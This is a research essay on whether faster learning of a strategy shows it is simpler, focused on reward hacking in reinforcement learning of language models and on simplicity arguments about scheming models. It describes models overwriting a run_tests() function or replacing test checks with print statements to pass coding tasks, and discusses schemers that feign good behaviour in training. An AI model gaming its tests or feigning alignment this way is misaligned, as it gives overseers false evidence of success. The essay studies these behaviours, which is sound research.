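# Why faster learning is an ambiguous measure of a strategy's intrinsic cost

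## The inference from fast learning to low cost

Reward hacking occurs when a model in training earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. A strategy here means any recognisable way of obtaining reward, whether honest (doing what the task was meant to elicit) or gaming (exploiting the scoring). A hack can come to dominate a model's answers within a hundred training steps, and a common explanation is that the hack is the simpler strategy and that networks learn simple things first. This explanation links two separate quantities, learning speed and intrinsic cost. Learning speed is how few training steps or samples a strategy needs to reach a stated frequency or success rate. Intrinsic cost is what the network needs to carry out the strategy, regardless of how the training went.

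In a typical example, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A function named run_tests() checks each answer. If the answer defines its own function of that name, the model's version replaces the real one, so the answer can pass without solving the problem. The prompt includes the function's name but no hint that an answer can overwrite it.

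Before training, the model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers, while it solved about a fifth of the training problems correctly. In every run, this hack took hold after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. After training, the model hacked in 79% of its answers to evaluation problems, and in another 14% it gave a correct solution but overwrote the tests anyway. That hacking overtook correct solving despite starting out much rarer suggests, but does not establish, that it had a lower intrinsic cost for the network.

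### How training works

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. They usually do this with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each small batch of data, an algorithm computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the prediction error, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it.

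Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning uses answers the model generates itself instead of examples. A program scores these answers, and the update makes high-scoring ones more probable. Each sampled and scored answer is called a rollout.

The training method matters for any comparison of learning speeds. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the target answer at every step, even if the model would never have produced it unaided, whereas reinforcement learning does not directly reinforce a strategy until it appears in a rollout.

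Wong and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same problem and compares them with one another. In its standard form, the advantage of a rollout is

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the rollout's reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

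In the Qwen3-4B runs, each group held 16 answers. An answer in the right format earned 0.5, and passing the tests added 3. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are in the right format but only one passes. The average reward is about 0.69, the successful answer has an advantage of about +3.9, and each of the others has about −0.26. These numbers are the same whether the successful answer solved the problem or overwrote the tests. The advantage formula has no term for how simple an answer was or how much computation it took, so if cost affects the outcome, it must do so in some other way.

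### Measuring how fast a strategy spreads

The most common measure of learning speed is the number of training steps needed to reach a threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacked once hacking rollouts outnumber correct ones within a step. On hard problems, where correct answers are scarce, a run can meet that criterion long before half of its rollouts are hacks. Their onset therefore depends partly on how well the honest strategy is doing.

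Another measure is the area under the learning curve, which adds up the strategy's frequency over the whole run. It uses all the data but doesn't show when the strategy appeared. A strategy that is absent for 100 steps and then appears in every rollout for the next 100 has the same area as one that appears in half the rollouts for all 200.

Researchers can also count samples. The Qwen3-4B runs used 256 rollouts per step, so 80 to 100 steps amount to 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. The choice of unit can change the comparison. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more rollouts per problem moves the onset to an earlier step, but each step then uses more samples.

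The speed of learning also depends on what counts as an instance of the strategy. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, trained two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with permission to rewrite the test function. Many rollouts tried to do so from the first step, but most failed because the rewritten tests still contained real checks that the model's own code could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly went back to attempting the problems. The successful version, which replaced the checks with print statements, spread only after that. A count of all hacking attempts therefore shows gaming from the start, while a count of rewarded hacks shows it taking off only after about step 25.

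Chance also makes a large difference. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training set-ups ten times with different random seeds, and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by about 24% on average, even though only the seeds differed. With a handful of runs per strategy, a difference between 80 steps and 100 steps could be due to chance.

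### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference runs as follows:

1. The network learned the gaming strategy sooner than the honest one.
2. What a network learns sooner is simpler.
3. So the gaming strategy is intrinsically cheaper.
4. Training favours cheaper strategies, so it will tend to produce gaming wherever gaming and honest work both earn the reward.

The first premise is a matter of measurement, with the difficulties just described. The inference depends mostly on the claim that a strategy learned sooner is simpler. This claim has some support from supervised learning, where networks often fit simple functions before complicated ones. But that does not imply that whatever is learned early is simple, since a complicated strategy may also be learned early if something else gives it a head start. Supervised experiments can hold the training data fixed while varying the function,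 but in reinforcement learning the model's own answers are the data, and one of the two strategies usually starts with an advantage.

The final step is a prediction about other training runs, and it holds only if cost itself influences what training produces. If the hack spread early because of something peculiar to one run, there is no reason to expect it to spread early in others.

Wu and Tang make a version of this inference when they write that their models, short of reward from honest solving, shifted to rewriting tests because the same reward was available there "at lower cost". But the experiments they ran to explain the shift changed how much honest reward was available, either by making the problems easier or by limiting how many correct rollouts could contribute to an update. Their conclusion from these experiments is about relative reward. The remark about cost may well be true,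 but it is an interpretation added to that result.

### Three meanings of intrinsic cost

"Cheaper" can refer to at least three different things:

- description length: the number of bits needed to specify the strategy in a stated language, or relative to a stated model;
- weight size: how much of the network's stock of weights the strategy occupies;
- running cost: how much computation the strategy uses each time the model carries it out.

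The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates the first two under the names "re-writing simplicity" and "parameter simplicity". Description length is how long a program would be if it reproduced what the network does in a language such as Python, so it depends on the language chosen. Theorists often disregard this dependence because translating between languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but Carlsmith doubts that this number is always small enough to ignore. He prefers to count weights, since they are a resource that training has to allocate, though he leaves open how to count them.

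The hack in the coding benchmark has a much shorter description than honest solving. A replacement test function that does nothing is two lines of Python, and the same two lines work for every problem, whereas honest solving requires a different algorithm each time. It is less clear which strategy needs more weight capacity. Qwen3-4B could already write Python functions before reinforcement learning, so the relevant quantity is the extra capacity needed to make it use one strategy instead of the other, which could be small for both. An answer that overwrites the tests and also contains a full attempt at the problem takes at least as much computation to generate as the attempt alone.

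A strategy can also have a low cost on one measure and a high cost on another. A stored multiplication table takes up more space than a rule for multiplying but gives answers faster. Anyone who calls a strategy low-cost should therefore specify the measure, because evidence of low cost on one measure may be evidence against it on another.

Carlsmith also warns against "trivial simplicity", in which calling a hypothesis simple just means that it has a high prior probability. It is easy to make the same mistake with strategies. If "simple" means "something the model already does often", then the claim that networks learn simple strategies sooner means only that they have a head start on strategies they already use often. That may be true, but it doesn't show what a strategy would require of a network that had not seen it before.

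### Cost in arguments about deceptive models

Interest in these costs comes largely from a debate about deception. Carlsmith's report concerns "schemers", models that behave well during training to gain power later. The worry is that a schemer and a well-intentioned model could earn the same reward, so something other than reward would decide which one training produces.

According to the simplicity argument, schemers have an advantage because many long-term goals would give a model a reason to play along in training, so SGD could settle on whichever of them is simplest to encode. A model that pursues the intended goal has to encode that particular goal, even if it isn't simple.

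The opposing argument is that scheming has what the literature calls "speed costs", because a schemer has extra reasoning to do. It must work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, and it must keep checking whether the time has come to act. If it also sabotages its overseers' work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage. "Speed" here refers to the computation used on each occasion, not the number of training steps the behaviour took to learn, so a strategy can be fast in this sense and slow to learn, or the reverse.

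Carlsmith roughly compares the weights a schemer might save by having a simpler goal with the extra computation it needs to decide to play along. He supposes that at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model's weights hold concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million weights, or 0.0001% of the model. A simpler goal should save even less than that, because a schemer also has to understand honesty and reward in order to play along. For computation, he imagines a network that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If ten of these steps are used to decide to play along, that is around 0.1% of the computation. On these figures, the extra share of computation is about a thousand times the share of weights saved.

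He presents this as a first, hazy calculation. The extra reasoning may need weights of its own, and so add to weight size as well as running cost. Ordinary choices, such as when to stop training, could also outweigh both effects. The calculation compares finished models and does not predict which kind of behaviour a network would learn first, so an observation about learning speed is relevant to it only if one already accepts that faster learning indicates lower cost.

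Arguments of this kind are still used. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis about a model's motives because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it directly requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. The first reason concerns description length or weight size, and the second concerns the computation needed to run the strategy.

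### Whether cost acts through reward

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a cost could influence training. On the "contributors to reward" view, simplicity matters only because it helps a model score well, because a strategy that uses fewer weights leaves more of them free for other useful work. On the "extra criteria" view, SGD favors simplicity over and above reward, and would select the simpler of two models that score the same. Machine-learning researchers call this second kind of tendency an inductive bias.

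Carlsmith reports an objection from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who thinks the two views describe the same process. One can hold the biases fixed and ask which model performs best, or hold performance fixed and ask which model the biases favour. Carlsmith is not convinced that this makes the choice of view irrelevant. He compares training to a house-buyer who searches very hard for the lowest price but also has some other, poorly understood tastes. To predict which house the buyer will choose, Carlsmith would look at price first.

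The distinction determines which effects of running cost remain after an experimenter makes two strategies equal in reward. In the Qwen3-4B runs, for example, answers were limited to 1,536 tokens (word fragments). An honest strategy that needs long programs would sometimes exceed the limit and fail, so its running cost would reduce its average reward. If the experimenter equalises only the reward for a successful answer, this disadvantage remains because the honest strategy still fails more often. If she equalises average reward with failures included, the disadvantage disappears, and any remaining effect of running cost has to come from a separate bias in the training process.

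The two strategies may differ in intrinsic cost even if they spread equally fast once their average rewards match, because matching the rewards may have removed the only way cost affected their speed. If a difference in speed remains, an inductive bias is one of several possible explanations.

The same issue arises in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), in which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predict a model's motives from selection through behaviour and from implicit priors over patterns of thought. A reader commented that a "speed prior" is hardly a prior, because slow thinking can count against a pattern only by lowering its reward, which is selection through behaviour. This objection has some force, because the GRPO formula takes no account of computation. Gradient descent might still assemble short computations more easily than long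 ones for reasons outside the formula, but that would need separate evidence.

### The tree-chopping agent

Readers have also drawn conclusions about simplicity from the order in which an agent learns things. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees on a small grid. New trees grow faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce. The agent learns continuously, without environment resets.

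The agent starts by moving at random and rarely chops anything, so there are usually ten trees. As it improves, its reward climbs, and it keeps chopping even when only one to three trees remain. In most copies of the environment it clears the grid completely, and a long period of almost no reward follows. Later it learns to leave the last few trees alone. In the end it hardly chops at all when six or fewer trees are standing and chops readily when there are seven or more.

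Some readers have taken this as a sign that agents learn simple goals first, since "chop whatever is there" is simpler than a rule with a threshold. There was only one agent, which ran on 256 copies of the environment for efficiency. The copies are not 256 independent training runs, so they don't show that the result is reproducible, although these readers have also taken them as a sign that it is.

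Shah and colleagues give a different explanation for the order. Until the first peak in reward, the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better at it always increased its reward. It had never chopped well enough to run out of trees, so it had no experience that would distinguish reckless chopping from sustainable chopping. The threshold rule may well be the more complex one, but the agent would have learned it second even if the two were equally complex. Starting the agent among only two or three trees would be one way to begin separating the explanations.

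The agent's prior experience is one example of an influence on learning speed that is distinct from cost. Four such influences stand out for language models under reinforcement learning. Reward can reinforce a strategy only after the strategy appears in a rollout, so its starting probability matters, although Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial hacking rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. The reward for gaming also competes with the reward for honest work. When Wu and Tang reduced the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, successful hacking began sooner. A model may also be familiar with a strategy from earlier training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating that made up about 1% of the fine-tuning examples resurfaced during reinforcement learning. Finally, task order matters. Deng and colleagues found that moving from easy problems to hard ones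 made hacking worse.

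## How well learning speed tracks simplicity when the training data are fixed

The case for treating fast learning as a sign of simplicity is strongest in supervised learning. The experimenter supplies the inputs and the correct answers, or labels, so two networks can start from identical weights, see identical inputs and differ only in the function they have to learn. Under these conditions, networks often fit simple functions, and simple features of the data, before complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

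### Averages first, finer detail later

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) credits Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) with confirming experimentally that convolutional networks, a common design for images, moved from simple linear functions to more complex, non-linear ones during training. The networks were learning to classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

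Refinetti's group wanted to know which features of the photographs a network uses at each stage of training. They trained four versions of a network from the same initial weights, one on CIFAR-10 and the others on three artificial copies of it. The crudest copy kept only the mean and covariance of each class (the average value of each pixel and the way pairs of pixels vary together). The other two came from image generators and were increasingly realistic. All four versions were then tested on real photographs. The version trained on the crudest copy was as accurate as the one trained on real images for about the first 50 steps. The versions trained on the more realistic copies kept up for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Early in training, the network seems to have learned little from the real photographs beyond what it could learn from means and covariances.

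An even simpler stage can come first. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks begin by giving every input roughly the same answer, the average of all the labels. They proved this for a simplified class of networks, observed it in convolutional networks, and found signs of it in people who practised a sorting task over three days. Language models go through a comparable sequence, according to work reviewed in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Their predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples.

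These results concern the order in which functions are learned, which need not follow their complexity. Refinetti's group also studied a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes with a straight boundary. During training, the boundary depended first on the difference between the class means, then on the covariances as well, and finally on higher-order statistics. The boundary stayed straight and its number of weights never changed, so its final position takes no more weights to describe than its first. Finding the final position, however, requires more detailed information about the data. A function that is simple to describe can therefore be learned late because it is hard to extract from the data.

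### The experiment with 256 mappings

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) compared learning speed directly with description length. Each of four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle) receives one of four two-bit labels, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. Ren trained a separate network on each mapping, with the same initial weights and settings, so only the labels differed.

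The 256 mappings include:

- 4 degenerate mappings, which give all four objects the same label;
- 8 compositional mappings, in which one digit stands for colour and the other for shape;
- 16 holistic mappings, which give every object its own label but lack that structure.

The remaining 228 give some objects the same label and others different ones. To measure complexity, Ren wrote each mapping as a small grammar and counted the bits needed to encode it. To measure speed, he took the area under the training curve, where a smaller area means faster learning. Networks learned the degenerate mappings fastest, and the compositional mappings faster than the holistic ones. Across all 256, coding length and learning time correlated at more than 0.65.

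This is good evidence that speed and simplicity can go together when nothing else varies. Ren then repeated the experiment with other networks, loss functions and optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), including Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

| Network | Optimiser and loss | Correlation between coding length and learning time |
|---|---|---|
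| Simple multilayer networks | 12 combinations of input, optimiser and loss | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| ResNet on images | SGD, cross-entropy | 0.67 |
| ResNet on images | SGD, squared error | none detectable |
| ResNet on images | Adam, cross-entropy | −0.51 |
| ResNet on images | Adam, squared error | −0.29 |

A negative value means that mappings with longer descriptions tended to be learned sooner. The mappings and their coding lengths were the same in every row, so the reversal must come from the learner. Ren suggests that the network's structure and the optimiser have their own biases, and leaves the matter to future work. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, and use an architecture that this experiment did not include, so the correlation may not have the same sign for those models.

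Ren explains the usual order by how training on one example affects predictions for others. Training on the blue box also changes the network's predictions for the blue circle and the red box, which each share an attribute with it. These side effects tend to help in a compositional mapping. In a holistic mapping, more of them push predictions towards a wrong label, and later updates have to undo them.

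Every holistic mapping in this task has one digit that follows colour or shape, as in a compositional mapping, and one that is an exclusive-or of the two. The exclusive-or digit takes one value for the blue box and the red circle and the opposite value for the other two objects. If a digit follows colour, each object shares its value with one of the two objects that differ from it in a single attribute. If the digit is an exclusive-or, the object shares its value with neither. The difference in speed between the 8 compositional and the 16 holistic mappings therefore depends on how fast a network learns one exclusive-or. Whether exclusive-or counts as complex depends on the language of description. It is short in a language that has it as a basic operation and longer in one that has to build it from "and", "or" and "not".

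### Learning curves as code lengths

Learning speed can also be connected to description length mathematically. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) imagine a sender and a receiver who both have a set of inputs, but only the sender has the labels. If both have the same model, and it assigns probability p to the correct label, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. This is also the usual training loss for a classifier, measured in bits.

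They can begin with an untrained model. The sender transmits the first label using the model's initial prediction, both sides train their copies on that label in exactly the same way, and the sender transmits the second label using the updated model. They continue until the receiver has every label. The total cost is

L = Σₖ −log₂ p(yₖ | xₖ, training on examples 1 to k−1)

The length of a prequential code (from "predictive sequential") is the sum of the learner's losses on each example, measured just before it trains on that example. The receiver also ends up with the trained network, although the sender never transmitted its weights.

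Suppose two learners work through the same four examples and finish with the same loss:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.85 bits |
| Learner B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.6 bits |

Both learners start with a 50% chance of predicting the label correctly and end at about 93%. Learner A gets there sooner, and because faster learning means a shorter code in this setting, it needs 0.75 fewer bits to send the same four labels.

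MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training labels, which take 199,000 bits to send without a model. Blier and Ollivier encoded them in 4,100 bits with a convolutional network. A code that explicitly lists a network's weights is far longer, since a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits.

Subtracting the finished network's loss on the same labels separates the part of the total due to the labels from the part due to what the network has learned. If the final models of learners A and B each have a loss of 0.1 bits on all four examples, the remainder is 1.45 bits for A and 2.2 for B. Blier and Ollivier interpret this remainder as the information that the weights contain about the data. That interpretation needed a proof because, strictly, every bit of the code describes a label and none describes a weight.

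Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the remainder is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. The proof assumes, roughly, that the network fits its training labels well without storing them one by one. They could not check that assumption directly, so they tested a consequence of the theory. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the remainder correlated at about 0.92 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. On the harder CIFAR-100, the remainder was negative for three badly underfitted networks out of 99, so for those networks it could not be an upper limit on description length.

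Under the theorem, a small remainder guarantees a short description, but a large remainder does not imply a long description, because an upper limit can be far above the true value. In reward hacking, fast learning could therefore be evidence that a gaming strategy is simple, but slow learning would be weak evidence that the honest strategy is complex. Even the inference from fast learning depends on what "description length" means in the theorem.

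### What the code length is relative to

Yang's group measure the description length of the weights against the range of weights that the same training procedure would produce from the same inputs with other labels. The sender and receiver also share the architecture, initial weights and optimiser beforehand, so these add nothing to the code length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the dependence on the training setup explicit. It treats a dataset's information content as relative to a learning algorithm, and the initial model's prediction determines how many bits the first label takes to encode.

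A learner that starts with a loss of 0.1 bits on each of the four examples above would have a total of 0.4 bits, even if the function takes thousands of lines to write out, because it already knows the function. For a pretrained language model, a short code can therefore mean either that a strategy is simple or that the model already learned it during pretraining.

The Qwen3-4B coding runs show how much the starting point matters. The model initially hacked 0.09% of the time and solved problems correctly about a fifth of the time. If these rates are treated as probabilities, encoding the first hack takes about 10 bits and encoding the first correct solution takes about 2.3, so the hack initially takes more bits. Its total over many problems could still be lower, because the same two lines of Python work every time and the bits needed for each use would fall quickly with practice. Neither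 the initial probability nor the length of the Python is enough to determine which strategy has the shorter code.

Details of training also change the code length. Blier and Ollivier found that one image network compressed the CIFAR-10 labels better once they added data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training. Large networks also tend to overfit the first few examples, so the early labels take more bits to encode. Their best network for CIFAR-10 predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 before its total code was shorter than a code that used no model. This slow start lengthened its total code, though it still ended with the best compression.

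The link between learning speed and simplicity breaks down more fundamentally in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own answers. In supervised learning, both learners have to encode the same labels, which are fixed before training. In reinforcement learning, a model that begins to hack trains on different answers from one that keeps solving the problems, so the two have no common set of labels to encode. The number of steps before a strategy takes over is also not a sum of prediction losses. An experimenter can fix a set of answers for each strategy and fine-tune on them, but this gives a separate measure of intrinsic cost and does not make the original learning speed a measure of it.

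### A short rule that gradient descent learns slowly

Even with fixed data and no head start, the simpler of two rules can take longer to learn. Suppose there are 50 inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. This rule is called a parity because the label depends on whether the number of −1s among the three is even or odd. There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 ways to choose the three positions, so about 14 bits is enough to specify the rule.

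By contrast, a vote among all 50 inputs takes 50 bits to specify, because each input has an independently chosen weight of +1 or −1. The label is the sign of the weighted sum. Gradient descent nevertheless learns this rule much more easily. Each input, once multiplied by its weight, matches the label about 56% of the time, a correlation of about 0.11. A few hundred examples are enough to detect most of these correlations, and a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero moves them in the right directions on average from the first step.

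The parity has no such clues, because each input agrees with the label exactly half the time, and so does the product of any two inputs. Only the product of the correct three inputs is correlated with the label. For a linear model, the average gradient at the start is zero.

A non-linear network can combine inputs, but its gradient is still weak. With squared error, the gradient for a weight w is, up to a constant, the average of

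(f − y) · g, where g = ∂f/∂w

Here f is the network's output, y is the label and g is the effect of a small change in the weight on the output. Only the average of y · g depends on which parity is correct. The 19,600 possible parities are uncorrelated with one another, so by a standard result the squared correlations of g with all of them add up to at most 1. Averaged over the possible parities, the squared correlation is therefore at most 1/19,600, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.007. That is roughly 16 times weaker than the signal in the vote, and distinguishing it from sampling noise takes about 250 times as many examples. The correlation will be larger by chance for some weights in a large network, but most weights receive almost no information about which three inputs matter.

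The problem gets worse quickly as the hidden group grows. A parity of 10 inputs among 50 takes about 33 bits to specify, still fewer than the vote, but the limit on the correlation falls to about 1/100,000. In 2022, Barak and colleagues reported that ordinary networks do eventually learn small parities such as these, typically after a long period without visible progress.

The delay comes from the way gradient descent searches, not from a lack of information in the examples. Each example rules out about half of the wrong parities, so a program that checked all 19,600 candidates would usually need only about 20 examples. A parity can therefore have a short description and a long learning curve. This is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because a long learning curve only makes their upper limit loose. But it means that learning one rule sooner than another doesn't show that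 it is simpler.

### Whether ease of learning is the more basic notion

The parity is a counterexample only if 14 bits is the right measure of its complexity. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) would question that. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, they argue that ease of learning is conceptually prior to formula length, which at best approximates it. They are writing about human language, specifically why languages have words for some meanings and not for others.

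Their main example is quantifiers, such as "some", "most" and "at least 4". Many of these are monotone. For example, a sentence with "at least 4" stays true when its description is made more general, so if at least 4 people went hiking, at least 4 people went outdoors. Networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than the non-monotone "at least 6 or at most 2". Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld later tested many more quantifiers and found that more monotone ones were easier to learn.

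The argument against measuring simplicity by formula length is that the length depends on the logical language. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a study of 65,536 logical categories in which every category has a formula of at most eight symbols if nine basic operators are available, but some need as many as 35 if only "or" and "not" are. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, avoids this problem only in part. Even if one ignores the constant added by translating between programming languages, one still has to choose how to encode a meaning as a string of bits, and different encodings can rank quantifiers differently by complexity.

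They also report a regression that predicts how monotone a quantifier is from its learning ease and logical complexity. Learning ease had a much stronger effect, and adding complexity improved the prediction very little. They give no coefficients, so the size of the difference is unclear. The result is also narrower than the general claim, since it shows only that learning speed follows monotonicity more closely than formula length does. That would also be true if networks were good at monotone functions for reasons unrelated to simplicity.

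The claim that ease of learning is basic holds only if different learners find the same things easy. For quantifiers, the order of difficulty was much the same for LSTMs, which read their input step by step, and transformers, which have a quite different design. But for Ren's mappings, changing the network and optimiser reversed the relation between learning speed and coding length. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept that their thesis is false for arbitrary sets of functions, because no learner is best at everything. They expect learners to agree only on sufficiently natural meanings, and they consider identifying those meanings the central open problem.

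The inference about reward hacking would still fail under their view. If "simpler" means "easier to learn", then a hack that a model learns quickly from a fixed dataset is simple by definition, and its simplicity cannot explain why the model learned it quickly. This is close to the trivial simplicity that Carlsmith warns against. The view is useful in practice, since a developer who wants to predict what a particular model will learn may do better to measure what that kind of model learns easily than to count symbols. But those measurements predict other training runs only to the extent that the order of difficulty stays the same across runs.

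### Frequent patterns and simple patterns

Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks might favour patterns that are very common in their training data, rather than simple patterns as such, and that common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, tend to be simple. They do not test this possibility.

The theory of linear networks shows how frequency alone could produce an order. Rubruck's group use a formula for two-layer networks in which each pattern's learning speed depends on the strength of the correlation between inputs and outputs. Apply it to a dataset in which every item has its own input and its own output, so that no item is more complex than another. If an item makes up a share p of the data, the time to learn it halfway is

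t = τ · ln(1/a₀ − 1) / (2p)

where a₀ is how strongly the network already makes the connection at the start (as a fraction of full strength) and τ is a constant set by the learning rate. An item that is twice as common takes half the time, and a stronger starting connection shortens the time further. Complexity does not appear in the formula.

Compression theory allows for both influences. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as a trade-off between the bits needed to state a rule and the bits the rule saves on the data. Suppose a crude rule takes 10 bits to state and leaves 0.5 bits to encode per label, while a better rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.1. The better rule takes 90 more bits to state but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description after 225 examples. If the saving applied to only one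 example in ten, it would take 2,250. In their experiments on partly synthetic data, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data as this trade-off predicts. More data can therefore steer a network away from a trivial shortcut, but it can also lead the network to pick up complex cues that turn out to be unreliable.

The rule that looks simpler can depend on the dataset. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) examines language models that can learn English syntax either from word order or from the nested structure of sentences. The models learn the structural rule later, and only some training runs generalise by it. The paper attributes the bias towards either rule to the characteristics of the training data.

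Ren's experiment rules out the simplest version of the frequency explanation, because each of the four objects appeared equally often, and the compositional and holistic mappings used each label exactly once. A subtler version remains possible if the patterns that count are pairings such as "blue" with a particular digit. A compositional mapping contains that pairing in two of the four examples, while an exclusive-or pairs "blue" with each value once, so the compositional mapping has more repetition. Which patterns are frequent therefore depends on what counts as a pattern, and deciding that is the same kind of choice as deciding on a language for descriptions.

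An experimenter could test whether models learn a rule faster because it is short or because it is common by making a short rule rare and a longer one common. Supervised learning allows this because the dataset fixes how often each pattern occurs. But in reinforcement learning, how often a strategy appears in the training data depends on how often the model tries it.

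## Exploration: how often a strategy is tried before it is rewarded

If one strategy appears in 10% of a model's answers and another in 1%, reinforcement learning has ten times as many examples of the first. The more common strategy will usually spread sooner, even if both are equally complex and earn the same reward. How much sooner depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into weight changes, and in simple cases it can be calculated easily.

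### Two strategies and a reward gap

Suppose a model answers a single prompt with one of two strategies, A or B. It uses A with probability p, which starts at p₀. An answer that uses A always earns D more reward than one that uses B. How many training steps does it take for p to reach one half?

Language models choose between options with a softmax function. Each option has a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. With two options, the difference between the scores is

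L = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is called the log-odds of A. When L is zero, the two strategies are equally likely.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the most basic way to train such a system, in which each step moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward. The change in a strategy's score is

η × (its probability) × (its reward − the average reward)

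where η is the learning rate. A's reward is (1 − p)D above the average and B's is pD below it. A's score therefore rises by ηDp(1 − p) at each step, B's falls by the same amount, and L grows by 2ηDp(1 − p). A small change in L changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = 2ηD · [p(1 − p)]²

Solving this equation for the time from p₀ to 50% gives

T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (2ηD)

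For a rare strategy, the term 1/p₀ is by far the largest, so halving the starting probability roughly doubles the wait. The bracketed part is about 108 for a strategy that starts at 1% and about 13.3 for one that starts at 10%. The rarer strategy therefore takes about 8.1 times as long, even though the calculation doesn't include how complex either strategy is.

Rarity slows the learning of A in two ways. First, few answers use A, so training adjusts its score very little. Second, the same rise in score adds less to a small probability than to a medium-sized one. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 takes a strategy from 1% to about 1.1%, but from 10% to about 10.9%.

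### How the update rule changes the head start

Other update rules give rare strategies more help. Under replicator dynamics, an equation biologists use for natural selection, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its fitness exceeds the average. With reward in the role of fitness, the two-strategy case becomes

dp/dt = ηD · p(1 − p)

Here the log-odds grow by ηD at every step, however rare the strategy is, so halving a small starting probability adds a fixed number of steps instead of doubling the total. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) derives this equation from an idealised form of training, in which each update directly picks the best new set of answer probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from the old ones.

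Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two strategies that standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)), which is small when A is rare, so the division enlarges the effect of the few answers that use A. D cancels out, so a larger reward gap between the strategies does not produce larger advantages. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting growth law, in which p(1 − p) is raised to the power 3/2 instead of 2.

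| Update rule | Growth of p per step | Steps to reach 50% | Time from 1%, relative to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax gradient | 2ηD · [p(1 − p)]² | [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (2ηD) | 8.1 |
| Replicator dynamics | ηD · p(1 − p) | ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (ηD) | 2.1 |
| Softmax gradient with normalised advantages | 2η · [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) | (1 − 2p₀) / (η√(p₀(1 − p₀))) | 3.7 |

When Heckel and colleagues' idealised model includes GRPO's normalisation, the ratio drops to about 1.5. The same tenfold difference in starting probability can therefore make anything from a 1.5-fold to an eightfold difference in learning time. A researcher who wants to subtract the head start from an observed learning time has to know which rule the training followed.

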